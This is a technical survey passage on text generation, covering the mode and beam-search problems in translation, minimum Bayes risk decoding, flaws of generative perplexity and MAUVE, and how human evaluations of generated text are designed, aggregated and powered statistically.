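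*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how an empty translation can be more probable than a full one. The source is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The model gives the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700, and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" about 1 in 15,000. The probability of a full translation is split among thousands of possible wordings, whereas there is only one way to write nothing. Longer sentences can be worded in more ways, which helps explain why Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens.

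A wider beam search explores more partial translations and gets closer to the most probable translation. As the beam widens, translation quality often improves at first and then gets worse, which researchers call the beam search curse. In one English–German test in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaked at a beam size of 10, and wider beams produced translations that were too short. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found a different problem in a multilingual system, where wider beams more often produced output in the wrong language.

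When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human reference, its BLEU score was 37.9, slightly above the 37.0 of ordinary beam search on the same sentences. So among translations of the right length, searching for a more probable one did not lower the score. They still blamed the model, because a good translation model shouldn't give an empty text the highest probability.

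Eikema and Aziz (2020) disagreed in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, arguing that the mode is a poor summary of what a model has learned, just as 100 heads is a poor summary of the coin. They drew 1,000 plain samples for each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. The samples generally resembled human translations more closely in length and word use than beam search output did. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language and the test set, between 3% and 33% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty translations each.

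The probability was also spread thinly over many possible translations. On German and English news, 1,000 samples covered less than 10% of the total probability on average, and for Nepali and Sinhala they covered less than 1%. The most probable translation may therefore rank first almost by chance.

Yoshida and colleagues accept that a good model can have a bad mode, but they attribute this to small amounts of noise in the training data. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty line or a copy of the source. A model that learned this data perfectly would have a good translation as its mode if fewer than one third of the examples were bad. But an abstract for a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ good versions, and then a share of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ bad examples would be enough to make a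 bad output the mode. Stories can also be written well in a huge number of ways, so cleaning the data is unlikely to solve the problem.

Noise can also make samples worse without affecting the mode. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story then has about ten misspellings, but the mode has none, because each word's correct spelling is its most probable one.

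Their experiments suggest that the most probable text can be good once we exclude obvious failures. When they fixed a length that allowed a full sentence, the most probable translations of that length were nearly always fluent and relevant. However, they could run an exact search only for outputs of up to 12 tokens, so the results are little evidence about whole stories.

### Choosing the translation most like the others

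Eikema and Aziz recommend a method that uses many samples instead of looking for the mode. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the translation that is most similar, on average, to the other translations the model might produce. It takes four steps:

1. Draw a number of translations from the model by plain sampling.
2. Treat each different translation as a candidate, and treat all the samples as stand-ins for a human reference.
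3. Score each candidate's similarity to every sample and average the scores.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose we draw 20 samples for the Chinese sentence about airport security. "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security" comes up 7 times, "Israel is in charge of the security at this airport" 5 times, and an empty translation 8 times. Our similarity measure gives 1 to a pair of identical texts, 0.6 to the pair of full sentences, and 0 to a full sentence paired with an empty translation.

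| Candidate | Times drawn | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Israeli officials are responsible…" | 7 | (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 + 8 × 0) / 20 = 0.50 |
| "Israel is in charge…" | 5 | (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 20 = 0.46 |
| Empty translation | 8 | (7 × 0 + 5 × 0 + 8 × 1) / 20 = 0.40 |

The empty translation is the most common sample, but MBR chooses the first sentence because the second one supports it. In general, for samples $y_1, \ldots, y_S$ and a similarity measure $u$, MBR chooses

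$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

If $u$ were 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the empty translation would have the highest expected utility, 0.40. Looking for the mode is therefore a special case of MBR in which a nearly identical text scores no higher than a completely different one.

With 30 samples per sentence, Eikema and Aziz's version of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scored 28.8 on METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference, and beam search scored 28.6. MBR did better than beam search on Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) and worse on German (34.4 against 37.1). The test favoured MBR because Eikema and Aziz also used METEOR to choose its translations. The method is also slow, because 30 samples require about 900 comparisons.

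The result also depends on the similarity measure. In *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026), MBR with ten candidates gave the best BLEU score, but three candidates gave the best score on COMET, which is meant to capture meaning. Although the differences were small, the paper suggests that using more candidates can favour safe, common phrasing. MBR remains useful with newer models. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026) found that it was competitive with other decoding methods and that correcting the model's probabilities improved it further.

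### Which findings hold for newer models

The models in most of these experiments had learned only to predict human text. Training on human preferences changes the probabilities themselves. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, examine the effect mathematically. In the usual form of this training, a reward model gives each text $y$ a score $r(y)$ that predicts how much people will like it. If training works perfectly, the new model's probabilities are

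$$p_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the model before preference training, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln p_+(y) = \ln p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

The average of the left side over a large set of samples from the new model is close to a constant, just as 100 tosses of the coin carry about 97 bits. The two changing terms on the right must therefore offset each other, so a set of samples with a lower average log-probability under the old model must have a higher average reward.

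The team checked this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, generating 2,000 texts with each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Across individual texts, log-probability and reward had a correlation of +0.38, so more probable texts tended to have higher rewards. When the team compared the averages for each combination, the correlation was −0.93, so settings that produced more probable texts tended to have lower average rewards. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses when we compare group averages.

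The −0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems. Tan and colleagues computed it from 50,000 averages, all resampled from the same 25 sets of texts. They also used the reward model instead of human readers to judge the texts. And they measured probability under the old model, so we can't infer from their result whether the new model's own most probable answer is bad.

It still seems that a story can be too improbable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tried to create pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking a model for a story to which it would give a probability below 10% didn't work, and if anything made the stories slightly more predictable. Raising the temperature did make them less predictable, but at least one story became incoherent and contradicted itself. The evidence is thin, since two of the researchers rated only four sample pairs, but it fits the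 improbable end of the likelihood trap.

Li and colleagues found that preference-trained models predict their own text very well, so sampling from them is much closer to greedy decoding than sampling from GPT-2 was. We therefore can't use GPT-2's loop rates to estimate how often current models get stuck in loops.

Empty modes have become rarer but haven't disappeared. Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions further trained on example instructions and answers. The prompts that still had empty modes were mostly open-ended. For another 46 of 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", as we would expect if these modes come from noise in the training data.

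The beam search curse no longer looks like a general rule. *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that wider beams raised BLEU but barely changed COMET for a translator built on a large language model. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) found that a beam size of 7 improved a specialized model's translations from English into roughly half of the 124 languages tested.

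The link between probability and translation quality was still weak in 2025, but Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) showed in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* that training can strengthen it. They collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 sentences, scored them with a learned metric, and trained a model to make its log-probabilities correlate as closely as possible with those scores. Beam search did worse than having a metric choose the best of 10 samples before this training, but about as well as having it choose the best of 100 afterwards.

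A model trained on a metric's scores may learn to raise those scores without translating better, so Wu and colleagues also asked bilingual speakers to rate 200 translations from English into Chinese. The new model's translation was rated higher 106 times, lower 32 times and equal 62 times. High probability can therefore be a good guide to translation quality when a model has learned to give better translations higher probabilities, which ordinary training on human text doesn't ensure.

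## Perplexity computed on generated text

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of machine-written text under a second model, which researchers call the scorer. They usually compute it over a whole collection of texts at once:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{i}\ln R(y_{m,i}\mid y_{m,1},\ldots,y_{m,i-1})\right)$$

Here $y_{m,i}$ is token $i$ of text $m$, $R$ is the scorer's probability and $N$ is the total number of tokens. Unlike held-out perplexity, this measure doesn't require probabilities from the system under test.

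### Why diffusion models rely on it

Most language models write one token after another, which makes the probability of a text easy to compute. A diffusion language model starts from a text of blanks or random noise and improves many positions at once over a series of steps. It can reach the same text by many routes, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. Even a model that fills one blank at a time can complete a ten-token text in over 3.6 million different orders, and a passage of 1,024 tokens has far too many routes to add up.

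Researchers can compute an upper limit on a diffusion model's held-out perplexity, but the limit may be far above the true value. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one noise setting in this calculation by 1%, and the same model's reported perplexity rose from 34.7 to 37.4. A lower reported perplexity can therefore mean a better model or just a tighter limit.

In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain that the field moved towards generative perplexity because such limits are hard to compare between models. The standard scorer is GPT-2 Large, and the standard source of human text is OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) follows this practice and says that lower scores generally go with more fluent text, but warns that repetitive text can score well.

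### Why less varied output scores better

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, trace the problem to a difference between the two kinds of perplexity. Let $P$ be the distribution of human texts, $G$ the distribution of a system's outputs, and $R$ the distribution of the model that assigns the probabilities. The two cross-entropies are

$$H(P,R) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) \quad \text{(held-out)}$$

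$$H(G,R) = H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R) \quad \text{(generative)}$$

The first term on the right is entropy, which is higher when the texts are more varied. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cost of using $R$'s probabilities instead of the true ones:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Both cross-entropies here are totals for whole texts, not averages per token.

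In a held-out test, $R$ is the model under test. Every model is evaluated on the same human text, so $H(P)$ is constant and a lower score always means a smaller divergence. In the generative version, $R$ stays fixed and $G$ changes between systems. A lower score can then mean that a system's outputs are closer to the scorer's distribution or that they are less varied.

Suppose there are four possible texts, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One system generates them in these proportions, and another always generates the first.

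| System | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the scorer exactly | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Always writes the first text | 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

The second system gets the better score although it never writes three of the four texts. In general, no system can score better than one that always writes the scorer's most probable text. The divergence term does little to prevent this because it averages only over texts the system writes. It heavily penalizes a text that the scorer gives very low probability, but it does not directly penalize leaving out whole kinds of text.

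Subtracting $H(G)$ would remove the reward for sameness, but researchers can't measure it reliably. In a sample of 1,024 long texts, nearly every text is different, so the simplest estimate is the same whether the system can write thousands of texts or billions. Researchers usually report unigram entropy instead, which they compute from how often each token occurs within a text and then average over the texts. Unigram entropy is zero for a text that repeats one token and about 5.3 nats for a text that uses 200 different tokens equally often.

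Unigram entropy can be used to detect the worst repetition loops, but smaller differences in variety still affect generative perplexity. If the divergence stays the same and the true entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, generative perplexity falls by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues show that changing the temperatures of three diffusion models between 0.875 and 1 reversed their ranking, although every setting gave a reasonable unigram entropy. They recommend running each model at many temperatures, plotting perplexity against entropy, and comparing models where their entropies match.

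That comparison assumes that a system with more variety within each text also has more variety between texts. Jiang and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. They took 512 real passages, with a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.44 nats, and replaced them all with copies of a single passage. Perplexity fell to 6.43 and entropy rose to 5.74 nats, so both scores improved.

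The researchers chose that passage for its good scores, but they also prove more generally that, for any collection of equally long texts, a system that writes at most three of them, in the right proportions, can match both of the collection's averages exactly. Generating more texts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimates of those two averages more precise.

### Word lists that score like trained models

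Franca and Tong built four text generators that need no training. The simplest, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. It repeats the list until the text is 1,024 tokens long, so its output is always the same. Mirror fills the first half of a text with random common tokens and copies them into the second half. Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases at random, and the fourth generator draws each token independently from the 64 most common.

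The table compares them with real OpenWebText passages and three trained diffusion models.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| CoBit-M (trained) | 19.3 | 5.39 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Random common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 |
| MDLM (trained) | 110.5 | 5.64 |

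The repeated list has the highest unigram entropy in the table and scores better than Plaid, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes readable English. The other three generators are weaker evidence because they beat only some of the trained models, and the random tokens have an entropy low enough that it would make a careful researcher suspicious.

Periodic-400 probably scores well because the text contains about two and a half copies of its list, so GPT-2 can predict the later copies from the first. Shorter lists, which repeat more often, did even better. Lists with a unigram entropy between 5.18 and 5.64, well within the range of the trained models, had a perplexity of only 4.7 to 7.1. On a collection of short news texts, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

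A trained model's texts can fall in perplexity while becoming less like human text, even when no one is trying to cheat. When Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M and another model, ELF-B, more steps to refine their texts, both reached a lower perplexity than human text but moved further from it on a separate measure. CoBit-M's texts became more like one another, and ELF-B's became more repetitive.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer case in *RangeSWA*, where they had ELF-B generate texts eight times as long as those it was trained on. Its generative perplexity fell from 24.4 to 1.36, while its unigram entropy fell from 5.15 to 0.94. They therefore report perplexity together with entropy and the share of repeated four-word sequences.

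### Comparing the scores with people's choices

Franca and Tong also checked how people ranked the trained models. Nine raters saw pairs of anonymous 35-word openings from twelve trained models and real text. They chose the more fluent, natural and coherent opening or skipped the pair. The researchers kept 300 comparisons and converted them into Elo ratings, a scale used in chess.

The raters put two models, ELF-M and Plaid, above real text. This doesn't show that the models write better than people, because each source took part in only 41 to 49 comparisons and 35 words are too few to show whether a text later becomes incoherent or repetitive. The researchers left out the untrained generators because their output was obviously incoherent, so the study doesn't test how far human judgements and perplexity differ on them.

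Generative perplexity agreed fairly well with human judgement on the trained models. Ranking the twelve models by their published perplexities gives a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.67 for Nemotron, the model judge that Franca and Tong recommend. The largest disagreement is over CoBit-M, which ranks first by perplexity and ninth by human judgement.

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making language models write about a chosen topic. They compared the generated text's perplexity under a separate language model with fluency ratings from a model judge, and found a Spearman correlation of zero across 48 combinations of model and method.

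In their examples, one model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is predictable without being fluent, and another described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is unusual but still fluent. These examples suggest that whether perplexity tracks fluency depends on how often the texts being compared contain loops or original phrasing.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

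Perplexity varies even among well-written human texts, for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts tended to score lower. The scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

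Short texts score badly partly because the scorer has little context for the first few words. For example, a sentence about the Roman emperor Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" had 187.9. When Wang and colleagues joined the two, the combined text had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either sentence alone. It would have been about 108 if the first sentence had not helped to predict the second. A system that writes longer answers can therefore get a better score without writing better sentences.

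Repetition has a larger effect. Repeating the last five tokens of each text three times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 22. A few extreme scores inflate the average of 412, but perplexity rose for fewer than 1% of the texts. The perplexity of one text, "To use absolutely no word that does not contribute to the presentation", fell from 140 to 17 when it was written out twice.

Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280 in a slightly different selection of texts. The perplexity of a single text can rise or fall. The sentence about wasted words fell from 140 to 107 without its full stop, while a line crediting a guitarist rose from 711 to 1,211 without its closing bracket. These changes are larger than many of the differences between trained models in Franca and Tong's test, although punctuation matters less in a text of 1,024 tokens.

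### Comparing sets of texts

The previous section suggested aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest possible perplexity. This would rule out most loops, but Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) show in *MAUVE* that bad text can also have human-like perplexity. They wrote a decoder that picks the first 15% of a text's tokens at random, then chooses each later token to keep the running perplexity close to that of human writing.

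Their alternative, MAUVE, compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It measures two kinds of error: writing texts that people would not write, and failing to write texts that they would. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect several thousand human texts and as many generated ones.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers.
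3. Sort all the texts together into groups of similar ones, 500 by default, and count what share of each set falls into each group.
4. Compare the two sets of shares.

The fourth step can't use the KL divergence directly, because it is infinite if one set has texts in a group where the other has none. Pillutla and colleagues instead compare each set with a blend of the two, $B_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)G$, where $P$ and $G$ now stand for the human and generated shares. Each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a point

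$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(G\|B_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|B_\lambda)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The first coordinate falls when the system writes things that people don't, and the second falls when it leaves out things that people do write. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points, and it equals 1 when the two sets of shares are identical.

Suppose human stories fall evenly into ten groups, and a system always writes the same good story, so all its output falls into one group. For an equal blend of the two sets, the point is about (0.05, 0.10), far from the (1, 1) that identical sets would give, even if every reader likes the story.

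Pillutla and colleagues tested the measure on web text from the largest version of GPT-2.

| Decoding method | Gap from human perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder built to match human perplexity | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy decoding | 11.3 | 0.02 |
| Plain sampling | 19.3 | 0.88 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.5 | 0.94 |

Perplexity ranks the deliberately bad decoder first and puts greedy decoding ahead of plain sampling. MAUVE scores the bad decoder and greedy decoding near zero. It also correlated at 0.95 with people's judgements of how human-like the text was, against 0.81 for the perplexity gap. Both correlations come from only eight combinations of model size and decoding method. For stories, the researchers had no human ratings and instead used the accuracy of a program trained to spot machine text.

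In Franca and Tong's test, none of the four untrained generators scored above 0.01 on MAUVE, while the trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.93. But the scores depend on the set-up, so MAUVE scores from different papers are hard to compare. With 128 texts per set instead of 1,024, every trained model scored higher, and one moved from eighth place to fourth. Changing the model that turns texts into numbers moved another trained model from second place to ninth.

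Comparing sets of texts can also hide rare failures. Jiang and colleagues propose a related measure and show that if a share $\varepsilon$ of otherwise perfect output is bad, the measured discrepancy is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If 1% of the stories are gibberish, the discrepancy is only a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them were. Because such measures score output by its similarity to human writing, a system that avoided the faults of the worst human writing could score worse.

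### A good story written every time

Generative perplexity can miss a lack of variety because it scores each text separately and then averages. The same is true of every score that works this way. If $s(x)$ is the score of text $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[s(x)] \le \max_x s(x)$$

and a system that always writes the highest-scoring text reaches the maximum. This holds whether the score comes from a formula, a model judge or a person. A reader who sees one story from the system has no way of knowing that everyone else got the same one.

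Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that if people in a human evaluation try to tell machine text from human text, a system that always returns the same human-written sentence does as well as a perfect model. Showing each person many outputs at once would help, but it is expensive.

The researchers instead combined people's ratings with the model's own probabilities. Twenty crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was. The researchers then used a simple classifier to separate human sentences from generated ones, based on the average rating and the model's probability. If the model gives a tiny probability to a typical human sentence, the system would almost never write that sentence, which shows a lack of variety. The researchers split the result into a quality score and a diversity score, where 1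 means that the classifier found no defect.

For news headlines, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised quality from 0.58 to 0.92 but cut diversity from 0.95 to 0.34. For the last sentence of a short story, copying the most relevant ending from the training data raised quality from 0.15 to 0.47 but cut diversity from 0.91 to 0.53. Human ratings alone would have shown only the gains in quality. The evaluation method needs the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't suit diffusion models.

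If a system writes the same story for everyone, how much this matters depends on the use. It makes no difference to someone who wants one bedtime story, but it is a problem for a magazine that receives a thousand copies.

### What the score can still flag

Generative perplexity takes little enough compute to run on every output, and extreme values are a useful warning. A very high value can indicate random tokens, damaged characters or text in the wrong language, and a very low one usually means a loop. The normal range should come from human texts of the same kind and length, and somebody should read what falls outside it, since the guitarist's credit and the whispering sock would both look suspicious. The section on model judges and stories uses readers' ratings to examine whether perplexity can also help to rank stories that are already fluent.

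For translation, the scorer has a more basic limitation because it is given only the output. Shuffling 1,000 correct translations of different sentences, so that each is paired with the wrong source, makes nearly all of them wrong. But the collection still contains the same texts, so its generative perplexity, unigram entropy and MAUVE score don't change. Checking a translation requires a person or a model that also has the source, or at least a reliable reference translation.

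## How a human evaluation is designed and reported

People can judge qualities that perplexity doesn't measure, such as whether a plot is coherent or a translation names the right country. To find out whether one system writes better stories than another, researchers first have to decide what "better" means, which stories to show, who reads them, how the readers answer and how to combine the answers. Any of these decisions can change which system is rated higher.

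### What to ask and which texts to show

Researchers usually split quality into criteria such as fluency or coherence, but they don't agree on what the words mean. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft's team judged to be 71 different criteria. They used "fluency" alone for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing, so two papers that report fluency scores may have measured different things.

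Fifty of the evaluations asked about several criteria in one question, such as "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Two raters who agree on both points will answer differently if one cares mostly about grammar and the other mostly about readability. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that such questions make the answers vary more, and it may be better to ask about each criterion separately.

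According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, vague criteria can lower agreement between raters and make results harder to reproduce, but well-specified evaluations cost more. A precise question can also leave out qualities that matter. Raters can answer "Does any event contradict an earlier one?" more consistently than "Is this a good story?", but a story without contradictions may still be dull. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021) recommends concrete questions and a trial run before the real study. None of the papers it surveyed had tested their set-up beforehand.

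The choice of texts can also favour a system. If the team picks the stories by hand, it may pick A's best ones without meaning to. It is fairer to give both systems the same randomly chosen prompts and to fix the length and decoding settings in advance. The number of prompts matters as well as the number of stories, since 100 stories from ten prompts are weaker evidence of how the systems will perform on new prompts than 100 stories from 100 prompts.

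Sample sizes in human evaluations vary widely. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, excluding translations. Among papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040.

### Who does the rating

Crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks online, are cheap and available in large numbers, but a researcher knows little about them or how carefully they read. Trained annotators apply a definition more consistently, though they may learn to share the researcher's taste. Professionals such as editors and translators notice more, but they may also mind things that ordinary readers don't. The section on stories compares crowdworkers with teachers.

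Few raters get much preparation. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) examined 28 experiments in detail and found that none included an explicit training session and only one included practice. Researchers sometimes rate the outputs themselves, although they know what result they hope for and can often recognize their own system's style. In Mei and colleagues' review, this happened in 13% of the papers that described their raters.

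The most common number of raters was three, followed by two. With two raters, one person's unusual taste makes up half of the result.

### Scales, choices and marked errors

With a rating scale, raters give each output a score, often from 1 to 5. The scores are absolute, so they can show that both systems are bad. But raters use scales differently. If a generous rater scores system A from 3 to 5 and a strict rater scores system B from 1 to 3, the difference between the averages mostly reflects the raters. Having every rater judge both systems avoids this. A scale can also fail to separate the best outputs, because a good story and a superb one both get 5.

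In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two texts. This removes the differences between generous and strict raters, but it doesn't show whether either text is any good. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 45 for ten.

Ranking gets more comparisons out of each reading. In best–worst scaling, a rater reads perhaps four texts and picks the best and the worst, which gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. This works well for sentences, but with four long stories, the rater may have half forgotten the first by the time they finish the last.

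Raters can also mark individual errors in the text, as they do in the translation methods MQM and ESA. The marks show what went wrong and where, but they suit faults in particular words, such as a mistranslation, better than faults like a predictable plot, which can't be traced to a single phrase.

No single judgement format dominates current research on longer texts. Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of papers, pairwise choices in 22%, agreement scales in 22%, numeric scales in 21% and ranking in only 3%.

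### Hidden sources, random order and attention checks

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a text, or whether a person did, because they may judge it by its source. Removing the names isn't always enough. If system A puts a title above every story and system B never does, raters will soon learn to tell them apart.

The order in which readers see the texts also affects the results. Suppose A and B are equally good, but readers choose whichever story they read first 55% of the time. If A always comes first, it will win 55% of the comparisons, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise, and showing each pair equally often in both orders cancels it. Yet Belz's team often could not establish whether a study had randomized the order, even after writing to its researchers several times.

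Attention checks are items with a known answer, such as a paragraph of scrambled words that should get the lowest score. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing one two-option check, but only a 6% chance of passing all four if there are four. The team should set the rules for excluding raters in advance, since otherwise it can keep dropping people until the result looks right. Excluding raters for disagreeing with the majority is also risky, because it raises the measured agreement but may remove careful readers with unusual taste. Only 6% of the papers in Mei's review reported filtering out poor data.

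### Raters who ask a language model

A crowdworker can now paste a task into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West measured this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up, estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

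These figures come from writing tasks, and the share of people using a language model could be higher or lower when they only have to rate. That share is harder to measure in rating tasks because a rating leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Attention checks are unlikely to help much. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to answer online surveys, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. His result doesn't show how many raters use such a program.

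A rater who copies from a model does a different kind of damage from one who clicks at random. Suppose human readers prefer system A 55% of the time, but 30% of the answers come from a model that prefers A only 40% of the time. A's overall share is then

$$0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.505$$

and the readers' preference has all but disappeared. More raters from the same source would not bring it back. The problem is worse when researchers use the ratings to test a model judge, since they may be comparing one model with another.

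### Combining the answers

The same judgements can give quite different results depending on how researchers combine them. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two people looked for factual errors in machine-written definitions of scientific terms. For one system, both people found an error in 16% of the definitions and at least one of them did in 38%, so researchers could report either figure as the system's error rate.

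Averages and majority votes also lose information. A horror story that half the readers rate 5 and the other half rate 1 has an average of 3, the same as a bland story that everyone rates 3, although a publisher would want to tell them apart.

For pairwise choices, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a score $s$ and assumes that the probability of a reader choosing system $i$ over system $j$ depends only on the difference:

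$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it maximizes

$$\sum_{i \ne j} n_{ij}\,\ln P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

Only differences matter, so one system's score can be set to zero.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats a third system, C, in 70%. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, and the score differences are their logarithms, 0.41 and 0.85. The model predicts A's result against C by adding the differences, which is the same as multiplying the odds. The product is 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C about 78% of the time, even if no reader compared them.

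Elo ratings express the same idea in the units used for chess:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points, and 70% to a lead of 147. In its original form, Elo updates the ratings after every comparison. The winner gains $K(1-P)$ points and the loser loses the same number, where $P$ is the winner's predicted chance of winning and $K$ is a constant such as 32. With $K = 32$, if A had a 60% chance of winning, it gains 12.8 points for a win and drops 19.2 for a loss. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices at once avoids this.

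Both methods assume that a single scale can describe the systems. Readers might prefer A to B for its plots, B to C for its prose and C to A for its jokes, each by 60% to 40%. If each pair is compared equally often, all three systems get the same score, and the ranking shows none of these preferences.

Ratings also look more precise than they are. Franca and Tong's ratings of diffusion models, for example, were based on about 45 comparisons per source. A system compared that many times with equally strong opponents could easily have an observed win rate anywhere from 35% to 65%, a range of about 210 Elo points.

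### How many judgements are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose readers choose A over B 55% of the time, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 783$$

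The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The study would need 194 judgements if readers chose A 60% of the time, and about 4,900 if they chose it 52% of the time.

With 170 judgements, the median sample size in Mei's review, the team would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the 55% preference. To reach significance, A would have to win at least 98 of the 170 comparisons, or 57.6%, so any significant result in A's favour would overstate its true lead by at least half.

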